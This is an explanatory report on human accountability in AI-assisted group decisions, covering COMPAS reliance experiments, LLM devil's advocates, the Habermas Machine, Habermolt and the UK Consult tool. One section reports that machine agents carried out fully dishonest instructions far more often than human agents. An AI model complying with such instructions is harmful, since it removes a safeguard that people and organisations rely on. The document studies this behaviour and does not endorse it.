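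In the California case, the government argued that it may choose to fund only work that fits its views, and that a contrary rule would "hamstring every future administration". The appeal court replied that declining to fund a programme differs from singling out recipients within it for their opinions. The researchers' lawyers said the agencies had found the grants to cancel by searching applications for words such as "diversity" and "climate change". The objection to punishing a viewpoint was the same whether officials had used a keyword search or a language model.

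## Experiments on groups that decide with an AI adviser

Councils, courts and agencies often give a decision to several people in the hope that one of them will notice what the others miss. Nobody in the Birmingham advisory group noticed that the West Ham match had never taken place, but we can't tell from that case whether one person working alone would have done better. In experiments, researchers can compare individuals with groups by giving both the same cases and the same advice.

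The results are easy to misread because researchers measure several similar-sounding things. Reliance is how often people's decisions match the machine's advice, and accuracy is how often those decisions are right. Felt responsibility is how responsible people say they feel for a decision, and blame is how much fault observers assign to them. A member of a hiring panel who follows a bad ranking may feel fully responsible for the result, or may feel no responsibility but still have to answer to the appeals board.

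### The same advice for individuals and groups

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked online workers in the US to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants saw eight facts about each defendant, such as age, race and previous offences. They also saw the yes-or-no prediction of COMPAS, a commercial tool that Florida, New York, California and other states have used. Ninety-three people worked alone, and another 233 worked in 92 groups of two or three. Group members discussed each case in a text chat and had to agree on a prediction.

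Everyone first practised on eight cases and learned the true outcomes, so they had seen COMPAS get three wrong. They then judged six more cases without feedback, with a bonus of 40 cents for each correct answer.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed the advice when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Correct predictions overall | 55.3% | 57.8% |

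Groups followed COMPAS significantly more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, but the difference in accuracy between groups and individuals was not statistically significant. COMPAS was right about only 56.7 per cent of the defendants in the pool, so groups lost through bad advice most of what they gained from good advice. Individuals were 10 percentage points more likely to follow right advice than wrong advice, and groups were 8 points more likely. Discussion therefore made people rely on the tool more without making them better at spotting its mistakes. Whether this extra reliance helps or hurts a group depends on how accurate the tool is.

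The groups did better in some respects. Individuals' predictions were 14 points less accurate for Black defendants than for White defendants, while the gap for groups was only 1.8 points, even though COMPAS is biased against Black defendants. This was the only one of five fairness measures on which groups and individuals differed significantly. Group members were also slightly more confident than individuals when they correctly overruled the tool.

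The chat logs give some evidence of why groups relied on COMPAS. Many discussions opened with its prediction, and some groups used it to settle a disagreement. "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine," one participant wrote. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups accept the advice when their members hold weak and conflicting opinions, and reject it when one member objects with confidence. A group that used the tool as a tiebreaker would have no reasons of its own to give an appeals board.

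Choosing members who think differently may not solve this. The 13 groups whose members differed most in their views on how race and the seriousness of the charge affect risk followed COMPAS less often than the rest (60 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent), but they were no more accurate. Chiang and colleagues warn against reading much into so few groups.

### How members divided the credit and the blame

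At the end, participants learned the true outcomes and used a pie chart to divide the credit or responsibility for each prediction. Individuals divided it between themselves and COMPAS, and group members also had a slice for their teammates. To compare individuals with groups, Chiang and colleagues expressed each slice as a multiple of an equal share, which is one half for individuals and one third for group members.

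When a prediction was right, individuals gave themselves 1.10 times an equal share of the credit, while group members gave themselves 1.01 times an equal share. COMPAS's credit rose from 0.89 times an equal share with individuals to 0.96 with groups. When a prediction was wrong, working in a group did not significantly change how much blame people accepted or gave to COMPAS.

The result suggests that groups were no more inclined than individuals to blame the machine. It does not show that group members felt as responsible for their mistakes as people working alone, because on this scale a group member who accepts a third of the blame scores the same as an individual who accepts half. Each member may still have accepted less of the blame because there were teammates to share it with.

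### Whether newer systems change the pattern

COMPAS gives only a prediction, while a modern system can also explain its advice in prose. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether more detailed advice and plain-language explanations help people judge when to trust an AI system that was right 75 per cent of the time. The kind of advice affected how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad. The participants decided alone, so the experiment didn't directly test groups, but the results suggest that the weakness Chiang and colleagues found in 2023 isn't limited to an old tool like COMPAS and that explanations won't fix it.

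Experts can be misled too. Cabitza, Campagner and Simone (2021), in *The need to move away from agential-AI*, showed more than 70 clinicians three heart traces, each with two conflicting diagnoses, one from an AI system and one from a senior colleague. Both diagnoses were wrong. The clinicians confirmed one of the two in 70 per cent of their readings, though some would probably have made the same mistake unaided. They chose the colleague's diagnosis more often than the system's, by 57 to 43 per cent.

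The more experienced readers did better, rejecting both diagnoses half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for the others. But the disagreement between the two advisers did not lead most clinicians to look for a third answer, which is a problem for any remedy that relies on showing people an opposing view.

### An assigned dissenter

A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view so that the group has to test it. People who play this role are often unconvincing because they don't believe what they are saying, and they may worry about their standing with colleagues. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave the role to GPT-3.5, a language model that OpenAI has long since replaced.

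The experiment used the same kind of task, with 350 people in 120 groups, but Chiang and colleagues deliberately trained its AI adviser on data that included no Black defendants with fewer than ten previous adult offences. In the test cases, the adviser was correct for 37.5 per cent of such defendants and 62.5 per cent of the others. Participants could not have learned about this weakness from the practice cases, because none involved such a defendant.

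Twenty-four groups had no devil's advocate. The rest had one of four versions, which objected either to the AI's prediction or to the view most members had started with, and either made three short remarks at the beginning or took part throughout the discussion.

Only the version that kept arguing with the AI's prediction made groups significantly more accurate. The improvement was 0.135 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269), probably no more than seven percentage points. With four designs and three main outcomes, a result whose interval starts this close to zero could easily be due to chance. No version significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong advice. The improvement came mainly from the ordinary cases, not from the blind spot, where the groups most needed help.

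The advocate objected to every prediction, right or wrong, so its objections didn't help members judge whether a given prediction was mistaken. It also repeated itself and asked about facts that were not in the file, and some participants decided to ignore it. Members of the groups that did best rated their performance lowest, and they found their teammates' information less useful than groups without an advocate did. A committee chair who relied on members' satisfaction would probably have rejected the only version that seemed to work.

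*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes a more precisely defined task for a language model. The groups had to choose the best of several job applicants, and members held some information privately. Groups in this kind of experiment tend to discuss what everyone already knows and so miss the best candidate.

One of the model's tasks was to play devil's advocate. It was instructed to name the group's current favourite, pick a rival and argue for that rival using a particular member's information, in no more than 75 words. It was not allowed to invent facts or to say which qualities mattered most. These instructions gave it something relevant to contribute, which the 2024 advocate often lacked.

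But the model challenged the group's favourite rather than a recommendation from an AI adviser, so this design doesn't test whether groups would resist bad advice. Such a facilitator might have helped the hiring panel compare the ten people on its shortlist, but it wouldn't have helped the applicant in 140th place, whom the panel never discussed.

Timing is another difficulty. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) lists as a main limitation of current systems that they cannot fully follow a live discussion. An objection that arrives after the members have privately made up their minds may only annoy them.

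### Judging before seeing the advice

In the 2023 experiment, participants saw COMPAS's prediction with the facts, before they had formed a view. Chiang and colleagues also ran a pilot in which other people judged the same pool of defendants without advice. Those people agreed with COMPAS in 42.3 per cent of cases, compared with 60 per cent for individuals who had seen its prediction. The advice changed many answers, which is a reason to ask group members for their own judgement before showing them the prediction.

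It is less clear whether forming a judgment before seeing the AI's advice makes groups more accurate. In Chiang and colleagues' 2024 experiment, participants in all 120 groups, with or without a devil's advocate, had to make a private prediction before seeing the advice, so the experiment can't show what effect those predictions had. A proper test has to vary the order, as Natali (2026) does by comparing groups that deliberate before consulting the AI with groups that consult it first.

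Private judgements are worth collecting even if doing so doesn't change accuracy. If the five members of the hiring panel had each written down a few preferred candidates before opening the ranking, the appeals board could see who changed their mind afterwards and ask why. Without such notes, nobody can check whether the members would have reached the same shortlist on their own, even if they sincerely believe they would have.

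Another possible remedy is to tell members beforehand that they will have to justify the result. This remedy is the closest to accountability as Bovens defines it, but neither of Chiang and colleagues' experiments tested it. The researchers mention arguments that people decide with less bias when they bear more responsibility for the outcome. Their own participants earned a bonus for correct answers but never had to defend a prediction to anyone outside the group. The bonus is a poor substitute for a duty to give reasons because it also rewards lucky guesses, which having to give reasons would expose.

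### Feeling less responsible

*Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) tested whether sharing a decision with a machine changes how responsible people feel. At the University of Jena, 399 people, mostly students, played a simple game about money. In the basic version, one person chose either €10 each for themselves and a recipient or €12 for themselves and €2 for the recipient.

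In two other versions, a second player joined the decider and the recipient, and the split depended on two choices. If both favoured the unequal split, the decider and the second player each received €12 and the recipient €2. Otherwise everyone received €10. The decider made one choice. The second player made the other in one version, and a computer made it on that player's behalf in the other version. The computer chose the unequal split as often as people had in the human version. Participants knew this, so they had no reason to expect the computer to behave differently from a person.

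Deciders then rated their responsibility and guilt from 0 to 100, before learning the outcome. The table gives the differences in points, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Deciding alone, compared with sharing with a person | Sharing with a computer, compared with sharing with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the outcome | +14.1 (7.6 to 20.5) | −2.4 (−8.9 to 4.2) |
| Responsibility for the recipient's payment | +5.5 (−4.0 to 15.1) | −3.1 (−13.7 to 7.5) |
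| Responsibility for the second player's payment | no second player | +18.7 (6.6 to 30.8) |
| Guilt if the unequal split went ahead | +5.0 (−6.1 to 16.1) | +0.9 (−10.4 to 12.2) |

People felt clearly less responsible for the outcome when they shared the decision, and sharing it with a computer rather than a person made no detectable difference. Yet any decider could still have secured the equal split alone, so on the strict test from the formal models of voting, each was responsible for an unequal one. A committee therefore can't rely on how responsible its members feel to show who could have prevented a harm.

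The one significant difference between the partners was that deciders felt more responsible for the second player's payment when a computer made the second choice. This was reasonable, because the second player then had no say. An earlier version of the paper, Strobel and Kirchkamp's *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (2017), reported a "strong treatment effect" on responsibility. The 2018 version and Kirchkamp and Strobel's published 2019 version report no effect of the partner's type on responsibility or guilt. The later versions give the fairer summary, though the intervals are wide enough to include a modest difference.

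Deciders' behaviour changed even less than their feelings. They chose the unequal split most often with a human partner, less often with a computer and least often alone, but none of these differences was significant. A much smaller 2007 experiment, which Kirchkamp and Strobel cite, found that 65 per cent of people chose selfishly when two had to agree, compared with 26 per cent when one decided alone. The Jena result suggests that the true effect is smaller.

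The Jena players never spoke to each other, so they shared a decision without deliberating as a group. The computer was also unusually transparent. Someone who works with an opaque model may find it easier to attribute the outcome to the machine, a question Kirchkamp and Strobel deliberately left for later research.

### How observers judge people who use a machine

The little evidence available does not support the idea that an official who hands a decision to a machine will be punished less if things go wrong. Kirchkamp and Strobel describe a 2016 experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in which people delegated a decision that affected someone else, either to another person or to an algorithm that copied people's earlier behaviour. Only 26.5 per cent chose the algorithm. Impartial observers could then reward or punish them for the way they had delegated. Whatever the outcome, the observers rewarded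 those who had chosen a person more than those who had chosen the algorithm. The experiment tested approval of the delegation, not blame for a particular harm.

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, found that people saw even a basic AI assistant as sharing responsibility with its user, although they strongly regarded it as a tool. They gave more credit than blame to assistants that were more active. Similarly, group members in Chiang and colleagues' study gave COMPAS more credit than individuals did for right answers, but no more blame for wrong ones. If this pattern holds more widely, an official who uses AI may lose some of the credit for good decisions and keep most of the blame for bad ones.

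In the Air Canada and humanities grants cases, courts were stricter still and gave the machine no share of the responsibility. A court has to name someone who can carry out its order, whereas participants in an experiment can divide responsibility however they like.

### Instructions that leave the misconduct unsaid

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had individuals instruct human or machine agents to carry out tasks in which cheating paid. An earlier version of the paper, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that people asked for more cheating when they could bring it about without telling the machine what to do, either by setting a broad goal or by choosing the examples it learned from. This was true whether they had chosen to delegate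 or had no choice.

When people gave instructions in ordinary language, they did not always ask for more cheating from machines than from other people. But the machines were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Organisations seldom write down that they rely on human subordinates to refuse improper requests, and they may lose this safeguard when they replace those people with software.

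These experiments measured requests and compliance, not guilt. People may give vague instructions because this lets them feel less responsible, but the results also fit other explanations, such as a belief that they are less likely to be caught. Whatever the reason, if an agency gives a system only a target, such as a sum to recover from benefit claimants, a forum may find nothing improper in the log of the agency's instructions. An investigator would have to ask what the officials expected the system to do to meet the target.

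### From a short task to a standing committee

Chiang and colleagues' two experiments and the 2026 facilitation study used real groups that deliberated. The heart-trace study, the tests of more detailed advice and the delegation experiments used individuals.

Even the real groups in Chiang and colleagues' experiments were strangers who met once, under assumed identities. Members of a standing committee know each other, keep minutes and may have to defend their decisions months later. Chiang and colleagues caution against applying their 2023 results to such groups. Their participants also had little expertise with which to judge COMPAS's advice. In the pilot, people without advice were right only 47.5 per cent of the time, so it was sensible for participants to rely on COMPAS.

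These differences could make a real committee either more or less likely to reject bad advice. Expertise should make members more willing to reject it, as it did for the clinicians. But a committee that has accepted hundreds of sound recommendations may stop checking, and junior members may hesitate to contradict a chair who trusts the system. Researchers have begun to study such unequal groups, for example in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026).

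The 2023 comparison itself also has a flaw, because people were not assigned fully at random. Twenty-two of the 93 individuals had been due to join a group, but were moved to the individual arm when no group formed in time. Both sets of people performed similarly in the practice cases, so this probably did not produce the large difference in reliance.

A short task can show that discussing a case does not by itself make people check a machine's advice, but not how often a particular council's panel would accept a wrong recommendation. The council could find out by mixing some old cases with known outcomes into the panel's training, attaching wrong advice to a few of them and counting how many the members catch.

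## The Habermas Machine and who owns a statement it writes

The experiments on groups mostly tested machines that advise people, but Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has built one that writes the group's conclusion. People with opposing political views each write down an opinion, and the system drafts a statement meant to win as much support among them as possible. In the *Science* article *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In their account, Habermas proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

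The statements in the study had no practical effect. But if a council adopted one as its policy, its members would have to defend sentences none of them had written, and perhaps reasons none of them had given.

### How the system produces a statement

A group usually has five members, who never talk to one another. For each question, the procedure has seven steps:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
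2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
3. A second, smaller model, called the reward model, reads each member's opinion and predicts how that member would rank the 16 candidates.
4. The software counts these predicted rankings as if they were ballots and keeps the winner. This is the simulated election.
5. The software repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners. Members rate and rank these, and a count of their real rankings selects one.
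6. Each member privately writes a criticism of the selected statement. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, which members rate and rank again.
7. Members say whether they prefer the first winning statement or the revised one.

The cycle could continue, but in the study it stopped after one round of criticism, about 15 minutes after it began.

Both the simulated and the real elections use the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. A statement that beats every other one wins. The method also prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which matters when one model has written all the statements.

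DeepMind trained both models on data from earlier groups. The drafting model learned from statements people had rated highly, and the reward model learned from how people had ranked statements. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025) report that the simulated election did the most to produce statements that groups endorsed. The result therefore depends heavily on how accurately the system predicts members' rankings.

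### What the study found

The study involved 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to be the mediator. Mediators received training and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, but members still agreed more strongly with the machine's after the researchers allowed for length.

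The machine took seconds, while the mediators took several minutes. But the mediators were not professionals, and the groups could not criticise either statement. The result therefore does not show that the machine would do better than an experienced mediator who could revise a draft.

Criticism improved the machine's statements. In three sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more effort into it, so the researchers ran another experiment. Everyone wrote criticisms, but the system ignored them when it wrote some of the revised statements. Groups gave higher rankings to the statements that took account of the criticisms.

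The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentage of members who agreed with a position and the percentage who disagreed, so a 4–1 split scores 60 and a 3–2 split scores 20. After using the machine, groups scored about eight points higher on average. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

Another 75 groups read and rated each other's opinions without any mediation, and their agreement did not change. These people did not argue with each other either, although the article's summary says they "directly exchanged views". The experiment therefore can't show that the machine does better than an ordinary discussion. Opinions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than whether a machine or a person writes the statement.

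The machine's statements included minority views as well as the majority's. In groups that disagreed, minorities made up 29 per cent of members on average. An analysis of the texts found that their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. Members' own opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The last test was a virtual citizens' assembly in April and May 2023. The researchers recruited a representative sample of 200 people from the UK for three weekly one-hour sessions. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one did not hear from experts. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and the researchers found some evidence that opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of them.

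| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is stronger for the first two than for the others. Opinions on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that slant in the machine's statements caused the shifts. Even so, easier asylum rules gained a slim majority among people who had heard no expert evidence and had never spoken to each other, so a government should be wary of citing the result as the public's considered view.

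### When the system mispredicts a member

Suppose five councillors use the system to decide what to do about traffic on a shopping street. Under statement X, the street would be closed to cars. Under Y, it would be closed to them only at weekends, and under Z, it would stay open. Two councillors rank the statements X, Y, Z, and two rank them Z, Y, X. The fifth, Dina, ranks them Y, X, Z.

Only Dina ranks Y first, but Y wins every pairwise contest because everyone else prefers it to their least favorite statement. Now suppose the reward model predicts Dina's ranking as X, Y, Z.

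| Contest | With Dina's true ranking | With the wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | Y wins 3–2 | X wins 3–2 |
| X against Z | X wins 3–2 | X wins 3–2 |
| Y against Z | Y wins 3–2 | Y wins 3–2 |
| Overall winner | Y | X |

The system swapped one person's first two choices, and as a result the street is closed all week. A different counting rule could have led to the same result without any error. In a common form of ranked-choice voting, the statement with the fewest first choices drops out. Here that would be Y, and Dina's vote would pass to X, which would then beat Z by 3–2. Someone has to choose the counting rule, as with the software that combined a committee's findings in the discursive dilemma.

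The councillors would struggle to notice the wrong prediction. Dina sees X, which is her second choice, and may well approve it. The two who wanted X have no reason to complain, and the two who wanted Z will assume the others outvoted them. Anyone with access to the system's records can look up the predicted rankings, but can't tell that Dina's is wrong, because she never ranked those drafts herself.

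The later steps offer some protection. The system repeats the simulated election, so Y may still reach the councillors as one of several winners, and they would then choose it in their real rankings. Dina can also write in her criticism that she would prefer to close the street only at weekends. But if she doesn't think of this, or the system gives her comment little weight, X remains the chosen statement.

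In their 2025 essay, Tessler and colleagues accept that no model is likely to predict people's preferences perfectly. They also warn that the errors may be systematic. A reward model may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or have trouble putting their views into words. If Dina is one of them, the system may predict her preferences poorly on every question, while her more articulate colleagues get statements that suit them.

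The essay suggests showing members the predictions during deliberation so that they can correct them, and asking a member for more detail when a prediction is uncertain. Few people would check a ranking of 16 similar drafts, but Dina could easily say which of the top two she preferred, which would have been enough in this case.

The essay also leaves open the question of who should be responsible for training and deploying such a system. In the street example, the council should answer first. It chose the system and could have asked its members to confirm the predictions, and by Thompson's standard of negligence it should have expected some to be wrong. The developer should answer if it knew that the model was less accurate for some people and didn't tell the council. The councillors would be harder to blame for approving X if they never saw Y, though any of them could have asked what else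 the system had drafted.

### Whether approval makes the text theirs

Groups often adopt texts that other people wrote, such as bills drafted by lawyers for parliaments or reports drafted by clerks for committees. Members can own such a text if they have read it, have had the chance to change or reject it, and can give reasons for it. The Habermas Machine meets part of this standard, since everyone reads the statements, ranks them and criticises the winner. But members have no way to reject all the statements and can only give the winner a low rating.

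A committee's clerk has usually heard the discussion and can explain where a sentence came from, but a member who used the Habermas Machine may have nobody to ask. In a session on compulsory voting in the *Science* study's supplementary materials, the first winning statement included a proposal that the government invest in ways of raising turnout without compulsion. No member had suggested this. It may be a good idea, and members could adopt it as their own after thinking about it. But if a journalist asked why the group had proposed it, no member could describe an argument that had led to it.

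One of Palomo Hernández's (2025) main objections in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* is that participants don't argue with one another. They act only four times on each question, twice to write and twice to evaluate, and always alone. They never have to defend an opinion or respond to someone else's. He does not consider this deliberation, and he attributes changes of opinion to the machine's "imposition of a potential agreement". "Imposition" is too strong for a statement that people have ranked and criticised, but he is right that the participants have not persuaded one another.

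Palomo Hernández also objects that the system must always produce an agreement. He argues that its designers misread Habermas, for whom people in a discussion must be open to agreement but need not reach it, and any result must remain open to challenge. Tessler and colleagues partly anticipated this in the *Science* article, where they wrote that a statement can reflect a range of opinions and that people may endorse it as the result of a fair process without fully agreeing with it. Their later essay adds that a statement could set out where the group agrees and where it still disagrees.

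This is a good reply to the charge that the system must hide disagreement, but the system still selects statements by how much approval they are likely to get, so a vague statement may do better than one that makes the members' differences clear. Tessler and colleagues think that aiming only for endorsement might produce short, bland statements for large groups. Small groups would be safer if they could also vote to issue no statement.

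Two of Palomo Hernández's other criticisms are weaker. He calls the system's standard of fairness utilitarian because it maximises average predicted agreement. A 2022 version did this, but the 2024 system counts rankings, so a member with strong feelings has no more influence than anyone else. He also objects that an AI model generated the questions and the designers filtered them, but he acknowledges that a group could use the tool on its own questions.

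In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra compares the participants in the Habermas Machine study to people in isolated pods. He argues that the system may create only an "illusion of consensus", because the study measured whether participants endorsed statements but not whether they came to trust or respect those they disagreed with. He also suggests that people may be less inclined to blame or praise a machine for what it writes than they would be to blame or praise a human mediator.

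The Knight Institute essay concedes that people who never meet miss out on trust and empathy, and argues that in return they can write honestly, because no one will judge them or need to know which view was theirs. This helps members who are shy or hold unpopular opinions. But anonymity makes the group harder to hold to account, because an appeals board can't ask who supported a claim, or why, if no one knows whose claim it was. A council could keep the opinions confidential during the discussion and record the names for later.

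MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises an objection by the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg that people may have approved the statements partly because the system seemed objective. That trust may come from misunderstanding design choices such as the ranking method. For example, a member who hears that a draft won an election may not realise that the ballots were predictions.

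The *Science* article provides some support for this. A separate group of 155 people thought the machine's statements were less likely than the mediators' to reflect the writer's own opinion. But they saw no difference between the two in how fairly the statements summarised the members' opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

Researchers could test the objection by showing two groups the same statement and telling only one that a machine wrote it. The article reports no such test. Perceived objectivity could explain some of the machine's lead over human mediators, but it can't easily explain why members preferred the revised statements to the original ones, since the machine wrote both.

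The essay puts more weight on the opposite risk, that people will distrust a statement because an algorithm produced it. It proposes explaining clearly how the system works, which should also help people who trust it too much.

The essay's main defence is that the system only makes proposals, which participants can criticise and then approve or reject, and that it should not produce binding policies by itself. A human facilitator could also edit its drafts before the group sees them, which would give members someone to question. Limiting the system to proposals is sensible, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will examine them. In Birmingham, almost everyone treated the advisory group's advice as the decision, even though the group could only advise.

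### What researchers have measured

Researchers have mostly measured approval of the statements, not ownership. Participants in the *Science* study reported whether they personally agreed with each statement, which is a stricter question than whether the process was fair. But someone can agree with a statement and still be unable or unwilling to justify it to a critic.

A few of the study's other questions relate more closely to ownership. In two-thirds of rounds, members said the final group statement expressed their current view best, and in one-third they chose their own original opinion. This is encouraging, especially as people usually said their view had not changed, so many may have thought the machine had put it better than they had. According to the essay, participants also usually felt they had influenced the outcome, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

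These answers suggest that many people felt the statement was partly theirs. They don't show that anyone would have defended it, because nobody had to. Participants spent about an hour on three questions with no practical consequences. The essay itself raises the question of whether people would still take part in good faith if something were at stake.

### When the members are absent

Members take even less part on Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate for absent users. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) explain in *Habermolt* that each agent interviews its user and stores what it learns. The agent can then join discussions without asking the user, write an opinion, propose a statement for the group and rank the other proposals. The site combines the rankings by the Schulze method. By May 2026 it had 159 agents and 140 deliberations.

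The agents' opinions tended to resemble one another. Low and colleagues scored the similarity of opinions within the same discussion. The average score was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users and 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic, though the size of the difference is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The agents may partly have been expressing the language model's usual view instead of their users'.

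Habermolt can also get a ranking wrong without making a prediction. When someone adds a new statement, the site puts it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents reconsider. If the councillors had used Habermolt and someone had added Y after X and Z, Dina's ranking would have become X, Y, Z, and X would have won until someone corrected the ranking.

Users can change anything their agent has written or ranked, and the site then recalculates the result. A weekly email shows them the action most likely to have misrepresented them. Another language model chooses that action by comparing the agent's actions with its stored information, so it may miss an error in that information. Users who never open the email still count towards the group's statement, but it would be hard to say they own it, since they may not know it exists.

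Low and colleagues also wanted statements that the agents would recognise as their own and that a policymaker could use. They compared ten ways of producing a statement, and none was best at both. Two language models scored the statements, so the comparison doesn't show whether the users would have recognised them as their own.

In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) proposes giving members more control over what a system writes for them. Software would link each clause of a statement to the contributions that probably influenced it. It would check a link by removing the contribution and regenerating the clause to see what changed. Members could challenge any clause that misrepresented them, normally up to three times a round, and those with under-represented views could make more challenges. Each statement would also list unresolved conflicts of values.

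These links would help the councillors explain where a sentence came from, although the links are estimates. In Zaghouani's example, the software reports with a confidence of 0.78 that two contributions probably influenced a clause. A member would still have to say whether the clause was what they meant.

The proposal also requires people to ratify the final statement and lets them veto it. Under Mohsen and Naumov's strict test, if each member had a veto, each would be responsible for any harmful statement that passed. But a single member could block a statement that everyone else wanted, so a council might prefer a majority vote in which each member records a reason.

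## AI summaries of public consultations and their human moderators

People who answer a public consultation cannot veto the summary of their answers, and few see it before officials act on it. The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses. Sorting the written answers by hand can take months, but language models now do much of this work in hours. If a model leaves out an argument, the person who made it and the minister who makes the decision will probably never know.

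Consult, a tool built by the UK government's Incubator for AI, sorts written answers into themes for officials to check. Residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, voted on one another's ideas in early 2025, and a Google tool then grouped and summarised the ideas.

### How Consult sorts answers

According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Consult*, an official record from May 2025, the software ran on the language model GPT-4o. It handles each question separately, and officials step in twice:

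1. The software adds background to the question and labels each answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
2. The model reads the answers in batches and lists the themes in each batch.
3. It merges similar themes and rewords them neutrally. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the themes might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper".
4. Officials edit the list and approve it.
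5. The model reads every answer again and assigns it to any of the approved themes that fit, with a reason for each choice.
6. Officials check the assignments and correct them by ticking boxes. A dashboard then shows how often each theme came up.

Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, studied the tool's first live use, in a Scottish consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Four policy officials worked on the list of themes, with access to the model's short list, a longer list from before the final merging, and a few sample answers for each theme. They split a single theme covering all "protected characteristics", such as age, disability and religion, into separate themes for each characteristic. Without that edit, an objection about disabled patients would have counted only towards the general theme.

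### How closely officials agreed with it

The evaluations measure agreement with a score called F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each answer, precision (P) is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer kept, and recall (R) is the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult had found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If Consult assigns themes A and B and the reviewer decides on A, B and C, precision is 1, recall is two-thirds and F1 is 0.8. The evaluators average this score over all the answers.

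A larger test followed the one in Scotland, with 125 people reviewing answers about disability benefits for the Department for Work and Pensions. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) gives the results. The UK government's press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives figures for the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales.

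| Consultation | F1, Consult and reviewers | F1, reviewers with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | 0.81, from an earlier consultation |
| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82, for two groups of reviewers | 0.74 |

Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60 per cent of the Scottish answers and 73 per cent of the benefits answers.

The design of the test favoured Consult, so the benefits result may not show that it sorts answers more reliably than people do. Both reviewers saw Consult's themes before making changes. People who start from the same labels and edit them independently usually end up further from each other than from the starting point. Suppose Consult assigns themes A and B, one reviewer adds C and the other adds D. Each reviewer scores 0.8 against Consult, but they score only 0.67 against each other. The test's two scores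 also came from different sets of answers, and experts had given feedback on the themes in between.

The method of testing can greatly affect how accurate a tool appears. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that a similar tool scored an F1 of 0.75 against people who had not seen its output, and 0.93 against reviewers who corrected it. The two tests used different questions, so reviewers' deference to the tool may explain only part of the gap. An early test of Consult treated a senior adviser's themes as the right answers. Consult matched them 62 per cent of the time, compared with 70 to 73 per cent for two policy advisers. Consult is probably about as good as an ordinary human coder, or slightly worse, which is still impressive given its price.

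Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses for the water review in about two hours, at a cost of £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The checking time works out at about a second and a half per response, so the experts can't have read them all. The Independent Water Commission's *Interim Summary of Responses* says that the comparison with human reviewers used a sample. Staff themselves also read responses from organisations with a stake in the review, so they were less likely to miss an organisation's argument than a private citizen's.

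### How a good average can hide a missing theme

Consult is more likely to miss a theme than to assign one wrongly. Reviewers added 1,671 themes to the Scottish answers and removed 763, and in the benefits test they added almost three times as many as they removed. Consult also rarely flagged arguments that were missing from the approved list. It used the label "Other" 47 times in the Scottish consultation, while reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given". Some of these changes were reviewers' mistakes, but in others Consult had probably recorded an unusual argument as no argument.

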